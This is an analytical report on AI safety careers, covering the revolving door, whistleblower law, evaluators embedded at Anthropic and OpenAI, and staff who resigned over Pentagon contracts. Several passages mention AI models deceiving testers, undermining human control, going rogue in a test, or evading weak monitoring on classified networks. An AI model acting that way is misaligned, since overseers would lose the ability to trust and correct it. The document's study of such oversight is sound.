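A regulator who hopes to work for industry later might go easy on a possible employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of US patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to work for, especially in years when those firms were hiring. Later patents cited these patents less often, a sign of lower quality, so the examiners hadn't simply joined the firms with the best inventions.

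The hope of a private-sector job can also make an official tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who expect to move to private firms enforce the law harder to show off their skill. But there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

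The difference probably depends on what the next employer wants. A firm that files patent applications benefits directly from a lenient examiner, whereas a law firm wants someone who has won difficult cases. AI evaluators face both incentives. A frontier company would like to hire the person who finds the most serious flaw in its model, but it may be less keen on someone who publishes an embarrassing report about it. An evaluator who wants a job there would have a reason to search thoroughly for flaws but soften the published findings.

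In a recent example of a move from government to a supplier, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). Constantin reports that he will help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need, and that he left after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. That tension suggests the company wanted his knowledge more than his influence with Hegseth. The hire shows officials who are still at the Pentagon that a supplier may offer them a job, and that prospect could affect their judgement. It isn't evidence that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while in office.

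US ethics law limits some conflicts of interest. Federal officials can't work on a matter that affects a company while they are negotiating a job with it, and senior officials can't lobby their old department for a period after they leave. These rules mostly leave officials free to take the job.

Some moves may well improve safety. OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who often criticises the industry and the government, joined to work on policy and internal governance. A ban on such moves would also keep people like them out of these roles. A delay between the two jobs, during which the person can't work on matters involving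 the new employer, would have fewer drawbacks.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws ban retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Their coverage varies a lot.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on defence contractors | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Lawbreaking, gross waste or mismanagement on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Doesn't protect leaks to the press; separate rules cover work for intelligence agencies |
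| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff at frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Leaves out most other employees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The AI Act exempts purely military AI, and the directive doesn't override secrecy laws |

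An engineer at a weapons maker has fairly broad protection on paper. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office or the company's own investigators. If the company retaliates, they can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general within three years, and can sue if they haven't received relief after 210 days, possibly without a salary in the meantime. The False Claims Act can also pay people who expose fraud against the government, usually 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Act would help someone who discovered that a contractor had billed for tests it never ran, but not someone who thought an honestly tested weapon was a bad idea.

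Classified information can be shared only with people authorised to receive it. Losing a security clearance is a particular danger because it can end an engineer's defence career even if they aren't fired. American courts are very reluctant to second-guess the government's clearance decisions.

At the end of 2025, US federal law had no equivalent written for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that May, but Congress hadn't passed it. In California, SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring the largest developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on their reports. But its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and excludes lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 would therefore probably not help someone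 at a frontier company who was worried about a lawful military use of its model.

The European rules give workers more freedom to go public. A worker can go public if they have already reported the breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems built only for war, such as those an engineer at Helsing might work on.

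### Assessors inside the AI companies

Outside assessors can help because they don't depend on the company for promotion. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR sent a team of six. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

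A company's power to redact can limit what outsiders learn from an independent assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about an AI race, but it also suits Anthropic's interests as a competitor.

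METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its own findings depended on them, and state its main conclusions about risk. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts could disagree. The report still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

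OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access. Sam Altman promised in September that they would have "employee-like access", and in November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly probably won't get in touch.

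OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. They also let the company redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

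The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo can explain the limits on its work in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo was already doing so by early December, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer.

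Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. Both points seem right. The right to describe the limits of an inspection is especially valuable because it stops a company from presenting a restricted inspection as complete.

### Conflict rules for evaluators

Assessors can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects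 to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet.

If all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. The firm could afford to lose that, but the specialist unit doing the work might not be able to, and that unit's staff will decide what to write.

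Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to step aside. He adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to a government examiner. METR also uses AI companies' models for free.

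This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a less convincing reason to ignore its findings, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate before. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do it. It would be more practical to publish the ties, as METR did, and keep evaluators off reviews that involve their close friends.

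Government institutes have firmer rules about money. A US federal employee commits a crime by working on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless an exemption or waiver applies. The exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded shares. Someone who left a private AI company with vested shares and joined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would therefore have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of work that affects the company. If the company doesn't allow sales, that person may be of little use in the job they were hired for. In Britain, civil servants at the AI Security Institute may need approval before they leave for certain jobs in industry.

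Such rules protect individual judgements, but they can't keep an office open. The Pentagon's test office was independent by law, and the defence secretary could still remove most of its staff.

### What an engineer can arrange before starting

The most useful personal measure is to write a list of conditions for leaving before the first day, because people find excuses once they know what has happened. "I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety" is too vague, because there will never be a day when it clearly comes true. A better condition would be "I'll start applying elsewhere if the company releases a product over a written safety objection and nobody answers the objection within 30 days." Another might name a particular promise in the usage policy.

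The engineer can give the list to someone outside the company and ask them to bring it up every six months. That person shouldn't own the company's shares or hope to work there. The list must leave out anything confidential, which is much easier if the engineer writes it before learning any secrets. Reviews should not fall in the weeks just before a large block of shares vests.

Savings make the conditions believable. Someone who spends $6,000 a month needs $48,000 to get through an eight-month hiring process without a salary, and more if they have to pay a lawyer. An engineer at a frontier company can save this quickly by living on their salary and treating their shares as money they may never see. They can also sell shares whenever the company allows it, so less of their wealth depends on its success.

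A lawyer is most useful before the engineer signs anything, when the terms may still be negotiable. If the engineer later considers reporting a problem, a lawyer can explain which law applies and who is allowed to receive the information. For classified work, the lawyer may need a clearance too.

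## What people who took these jobs report

It is hard to find anyone who has joined a weapons maker to learn quality assurance, moved into AI safety, and written about whether the plan worked. But many people have written about part of that path. Some brought methods from nuclear plants and military aircraft into AI, and some left AI companies in protest. Others joined those companies with open doubts, or served in the armed forces and later assessed how their service had affected their careers.

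### From reactors, jets and submarines to AI

Heidy Khlaaf used to audit the safety of systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants, partly at Adelard, a London consultancy that helped to develop the modern safety case. She then applied hazard analysis to Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes code. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), which she wrote with OpenAI staff, looks for ways the model could do harm, such as writing insecure code for programmers who trust it too much. In 2023, at the security firm Trail of Bits, she proposed that developers write down the conditions in which an AI system is meant to work before anyone judges whether it is safe, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars.

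Khlaaf later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She has argued there that general-purpose models are too unreliable to choose military targets, and that worries about AI helping to make biological weapons have drawn attention away from the use of AI in military targeting. Her skills carried over, but they led her to see the problem differently from most people who take a job to prepare for AI safety work.

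Missy Cummings flew fighter jets for the US Navy in the 1990s. She lost friends to training accidents, blamed some of the deaths on badly designed cockpits, and went on to study how people work with automated machines. From 2021 she spent about a year as a senior adviser at the US road safety regulator. In a 2023 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she drew lessons from self-driving cars for AI in general. One is that automation doesn't get rid of human error, because programmers make mistakes in place of drivers. Another is that engineers have to maintain a model after its release, because conditions keep changing from those in its training data.

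Philip Koopman served as a US Navy submarine officer and designed computer hardware before he became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He was the main author of UL 4600 (2020), a safety standard for self-driving vehicles built around a safety case. It gives engineers long lists of things they may have forgotten and requires them to explain how they dealt with each one or why it doesn't apply. It sets no pass mark for road tests.

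These careers are good evidence that the methods can move between fields, but weaker evidence for spending three years in industry. All three built on long research careers, and nothing in their public biographies suggests that they took their early jobs with AI safety in mind. Cummings and Koopman have also worked mainly on vehicles, which suit hazard analysis much better than chatbots do.

Roberts (2023), a defence buyer who joined the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the US Senate that buying AI well took different skills from buying weapons or large aircraft. Roberts realised how much AI mattered only after starting the job, through more reading and better access to information.

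### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner was an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the department. He began campaigning for Google to end those sales. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, he widened his campaign to cover military contracts.

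Turner reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if one or two people it couldn't replace were ready to leave. He also distrusted large coalitions, because the company could break one up by offering retention bonuses to a few senior members. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

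About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and Turner recruited eight of the 18 people from Google DeepMind who signed it. The New York Times then reported that the brief had made some officials more worried that Google might back out of a contract. Their worry was probably the campaign's clearest effect, and it may have delayed the deal.

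Turner also used his holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. They contain two main limits:

- Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them would fail, even if a person officially approved every one.
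- Google's AI could not turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals unless investigators already had specific reasons to look at that person. This would cover data that an agency had bought from a broker.

The terms would still allow missile defence, logistics, and research that doesn't involve real targets. Intelligence analysis could continue within the limit on profiling. Anything close to either limit would have to run where Google could monitor it and switch it off. The Pentagon could use a model on a network cut off from Google only if engineers had removed the model's general targeting and profiling abilities.

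A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against the limits, normally within ten working days. Four members would come from AI research, two from the part of Google that sells to governments, and one from outside both. The body couldn't block a contract, but each year the company would have to tell its AI staff how many times its leaders had overruled the body. Anyone who wanted to change or abolish it would have to give 30 days' notice and reveal its unresolved findings.

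A system safety engineer would recognise much of this. The limits are specific enough to check, a named person is responsible for each decision, and the notice period works as a form of change control. The rule about speed is particularly good, because applying it to Maven would have meant asking whether analysts had time to judge each of more than 1,000 targets in a day. Removing dangerous abilities is the least convincing part, because further training can often restore them. The body's power would also have depended on embarrassing the leadership, which had already accepted some embarrassment when it dropped the old pledge on weapons.

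Google never made the Pentagon this offer. Dean had lunch with Turner but didn't take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sent the proposal to two senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues seemed excited about it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an assessment. Google signed its deal in April, and Turner found out from a group chat.

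Turner left on 9 June without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he concludes that society can't rely on people with ethical motives to stand firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. He rejects the common argument that people should stay at a company to keep a "seat at the table". In his view, the Pentagon deal was the clearest test that Google's AI work would ever face, and those who had a seat didn't obtain a single binding limit.

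That conclusion is a bit too strong for one case. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and that the Pentagon would have refused the proposed terms anyway, though Google could then have walked away. He also reports that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. So reviewers inside the company could still stop a project when they could see what it was for, but a contract for any lawful purpose gave them no particular use to object to.

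Turner also worried about AI safety in the narrower sense. On a classified network, Google's staff can't check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and Turner expects that the military won't have trained people to do it. A model with bad aims would then have weak supervision and access to powerful people. An engineer who knows how to monitor a system in use could do valuable work on this problem, but probably only as a government employee.

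### Three more resignations at Google

René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, gave notice in June over the company's AI deal with the Pentagon. In his resignation letter, which TechRadar quotes, he argued that the US government has repeatedly used "any lawful purpose" to cover violations of international law. He also feared that the deal could lead to mass surveillance of people in the European Union, where he lives. According to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he found the decision hard only because he could still do good in Android security. He had a tenured university post and didn't depend on Google's money, and he said he didn't blame colleagues who stayed.

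Sofia Liguori's circumstances at work changed more than those of anyone else in this section. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023, seeing it as a "dream company" where she could work close to scientists from other fields. She first worked on AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she started to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon deal in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

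Her resignation letter covers much more than military contracts. She told colleagues that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall, and that racing to release AI agents in the present political climate was a terrible idea. Biddle contrasts her with researchers who quit because they fear that AI will turn against humanity. Her account is therefore good evidence about mission drift, but not about whether a job at a frontier company prepares people to reduce the risk of AI turning against humanity.

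Liguori spoke out before and after she resigned. The Next Web reported that in the spring she told Bloomberg the company's assurances were "all left very broad" and that AI agents were especially worrying because of their independence. In October she spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, reports that she said she is in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She decided that stating facts isn't criticism. She also said that staff feel watched and are afraid of damaging their careers.

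Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published a critical essay, *Trust is not Governance*, before he resigned in early October. It reached much the same view as Turner's. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses, and too weak for developing superintelligent AI safely later on. If a company can't keep control of a chatbot it sells to an army, its promises about much more powerful systems are harder to believe.

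Google replied that it reviews government contracts worldwide through a consistent process that includes its usage policy and AI principles. It said that employees can raise concerns safely and that strict rules forbid retaliation. 王 gives no example of a concern that changed a contract. The fear Liguori describes and the rules Google describes can both be real, since people may not trust a rule until they have seen it protect someone.

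### A call for nuclear methods at OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, including the safety reports the company publishes when it launches a model. He quit in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI succeeded through trial and error, but that this no longer works when a single error could be very serious. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during a test. Robinson thinks his former colleagues are clever and well-meaning but can't take enough care while they rush from one launch to the next.

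He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. This is the strongest support anyone inside a frontier company has given to the idea that AI needs industrial safety skills.

Robinson's account doesn't quite support taking an industry job to learn nuclear safety methods, though. Khlaaf had brought nuclear experience to OpenAI's Codex several years earlier. If the company still isn't careful enough, the reason may be the speed of its launches rather than a shortage of people who can analyse hazards. New safety engineers would face the same pace. Robinson's expertise was also in telling the public about safety, so his account is more reliable on how OpenAI prepares a launch than on how well a nuclear plant's methods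 would suit the company.

OpenAI said it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving how it monitors models in use. It also promised that its models wouldn't become more capable than it could safely manage. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for its claims. A system safety engineer would want to know whether OpenAI then changed the model's design or just kept training it until it passed.

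### Sharma's departure from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 after finishing a doctorate, and later led its safeguards research team. He resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he had studied why models flatter their users, developed and put into production defences against people using AI for bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases. So at least one person learned a good deal about assurance at a frontier AI company without working on weapons first.

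Anthropic's biological weapons filters were later off for some traffic for 11 months, and Sharma worked at the company for about nine of those. There is no public sign that he knew about the gap or was responsible for it. But it shows how different inventing a safeguard is from the duller work of checking every day that it is running. People in a research team can become very good at inventing safeguards while getting little practice at checking them.

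Sharma gave few details about why he left Anthropic. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet, and hadn't expected so much attention. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Anthropic broke a particular promise or whether he was describing the pressure people feel at almost any ambitious company.

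### Joining or staying with doubts

Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic shape the character of its Claude models. Before he started, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he thought his own work there could do good. He also considered how working there might limit what he could say and influence what he believed.

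Writing this down in advance is useful because he and his readers can compare his later views with it. But it doesn't yet show how the job turned out, since someone can predict the pressures correctly and still give in to them.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, partly because he thought DeepMind's leaders should give better support to security and privacy research. He discussed his complaints with Google colleagues but kept the details private because he saw no compelling public interest in them. He wrote in *Career Update* that he planned to spend a year working on safety and security at Anthropic, then choose between staying, academia and independent work. Setting a date to reconsider is a good way to avoid staying in a temporary job by default.

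Hassabis has given the fullest defence of staying. When Google was buying DeepMind and in later talks, he wanted a legal structure that would keep AI safe without relying on trust. Google refused to give DeepMind a partly independent board. He told his biographer that he then decided to build trust inside Google, because he thought a board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis and people tend to draw fixed limits in the wrong places. He described this as moving from idealist to realist.

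This argument has some merit, since OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive in 2023 and failed. Turner replies that a person with a say in decisions faces the same crisis as a board would, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The lack of binding limits in the April contract supports Turner's view.

Dean's case is harder to interpret, and outsiders can only guess whether he left in protest or had been content at Google. He stayed after the Pentagon deal, despite his pledge, then left in August to launch a startup. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but noted that no public information links his departure to the deal. Dean said that he and his co-founders wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and that Google's chief executive had held several meetings to try to keep them.

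### What two military officers gained

*Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital* recommends a short period of service to some people early in their careers, and says six or eight years are probably no more useful than three or four. The writer became a US Army lawyer in 2011, deployed to Afghanistan twice and advised on many strikes. She was working at Open Philanthropy when she wrote the essay.

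The Army taught her how a large bureaucracy works and how people behave under its rules. Soldiers must follow strict rules for storing and transporting ammunition. If returning unused rounds takes too much paperwork, a unit will fire them all at the range, which removes the storage hazard in a way the rule-writers didn't intend. Anyone who writes safety procedures for an AI company should expect staff to find similar shortcuts.

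Her service also gave her more credibility than she thought it deserved, because people assumed she knew all about defence and foreign policy. A former member of the National Guard replied that people who serve gain little real knowledge of these subjects, and compared the assumption to expecting a Peace Corps volunteer to understand development economics. She agreed. This credibility may matter a lot for policy jobs, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a model is deceiving its testers.

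She describes unusually clearly how an employer can change a person. At first she felt that she was acting, and hummed a patriotic tune under her breath to make saluting feel natural. Years later, she remembered calling an old professor "sir", though she never had. She came to see beauty in hierarchy and nationalism, which she had once disliked. She believes she added to her values without losing any, and that the change made her better at understanding people who disagree with her. She may well be right, but someone whose memories had shifted in this way would find it hard to check. The National Guard veteran didn't notice the same effect, and she suspected part-time service was too short to produce it.

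The strikes didn't trouble her much morally, because the rules were strict by then and her job was to reduce harm. She found her time as a military prosecutor harder. She also warns that soldiers can't choose their job, their city or their boss, and that failing to turn up for work is a crime. An engineer's list of conditions for leaving is of little use in the armed forces until the term of service ends.

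A Royal Navy officer's plan was much closer to one an engineer at Lockheed Martin might have. He had spent four years around effective altruism and wanted to run operations for its charities, but he graduated at the start of the pandemic with almost no relevant experience. He joined the Navy, which was willing to train him. He spent about 700 hours in charge of a ship's bridge, then served on an attack submarine, where he had to learn the basics of about 35 engineering systems.

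In port he was sometimes responsible for the whole submarine for 24 hours, and had to make sure one team's maintenance didn't endanger another's. During one such day he dealt with a security incident, a brief fear of a torpedo attack, and two mechanical problems that put lives at risk. Few AI researchers have done this kind of operational safety work. But he worked 85 to 100 hours a week at sea, at worst with four hours of broken sleep a day, and few colleagues shared his values.

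He once thought of staying for 20 or 30 years to influence nuclear policy. A retired rear admiral talked him out of it by estimating that, even if he became a submarine captain, he would have a 20% chance of then reaching a suitable post. He left after about four years, glad he had joined but sure he shouldn't stay longer. He now works in AI security and says his military experience is what makes him useful there.

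His case comes closest to a success for the whole plan, since he joined for career capital, left on time and ended up in the field. But he was aiming for charity operations, so his move into AI security was partly luck. He wrote his first account partly to show employers what his CV was worth, and he now runs a project that helps other military people into similar careers. He admits that a veteran is unlikely to look like the safest choice to an employer with hundreds of applicants.

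### Skills, purpose and freedom to speak

| Person | Did the skills prove useful? | Did the employer's purpose hold? | Could they speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf, Cummings and Koopman | Yes, in AI assurance and vehicle safety | Not a main theme of their work | Yes, mostly as researchers |
| Turner | Too early to say | No | Yes, but he kept private talks private |
| Liguori | Too early to say | No | She spoke despite her contract |
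| Robinson | Too early to say | He thought care had fallen behind | Yes, after leaving |
| Sharma | Yes, while at Anthropic | He described constant pressure | He chose to give few details |
| Carlsmith | Too early to say | He joined expecting problems | Yes, before starting |
| Army lawyer | Yes, mainly for credibility and bureaucracy | Yes | Yes |
| Navy officer | Yes, in AI security | Yes | Only in part, because much was secret |

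The veterans had the most dangerous employers but were the least surprised by what those employers did, because people who join a navy know that it may sink ships. The people who felt misled had gone to Google to work on alignment, phone security or power grids. An engineer who fears being drawn into something they didn't agree to may therefore face less risk of that at an openly military employer, though this doesn't reduce the harm they help to cause.

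The people here who left complained about what their employer did with the work, or how fast it moved. None left because the skills were useless. This mildly supports the idea that such jobs build career capital, but most of the people who left in 2026 haven't had time to use theirs.

How freely people could speak depended a good deal on how much they stood to lose. Mayrhofer had tenure, and Turner was willing to be unemployed. A colleague with a mortgage and a work visa might have fully agreed with them but stayed quiet to protect their job.

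### Why these stories are weak evidence

People who leave in anger have more reason to write about their jobs than people who are content. Suppose that 100 people take jobs like these, 15 leave in protest, and 85 are satisfied. If 40% of the protesters publish an account but only 2% of the rest do, readers will find six unhappy accounts and one or two happy ones. They might conclude that about 80% of these jobs go wrong, when the true figure is 15%.

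Accounts from people who moved into AI safety successfully have the opposite bias. Khlaaf's career is easy to find because the move succeeded. Defence engineers who applied to many AI safety organisations and gave up probably haven't written about it.

Secrecy accounts for the biggest gap in these reports, which is that none comes from a system safety engineer at a weapons maker, the job the whole argument is about. The Navy officer could describe one operation only because his superiors had approved the story for the press.

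Even an honest writer may give a simpler reason for leaving than the real one. Turner's essay is about the Pentagon deal, but on 1 January, before the campaign began, he had recorded a forecast about whether he would leave Google DeepMind that year. He says he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed. The deal seems to have affected when he left, but perhaps not whether he would leave at all. He also warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations.

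A better study would sign people up when they start the job, record what they hope to do next, and find out three or five years later what they did. It needn't be large. If the true share who move into AI safety is around 40%, then estimating it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92.2,

or 93 people. With that number, a researcher could tell the 20% chance of moving in the worked example from the 60% chance, and so tell a clear loss from a clear gain. MATS already tracks where its fellows go, so the method is practical, but nobody appears to have tried it with engineers who enter defence or industry intending to move into AI safety.
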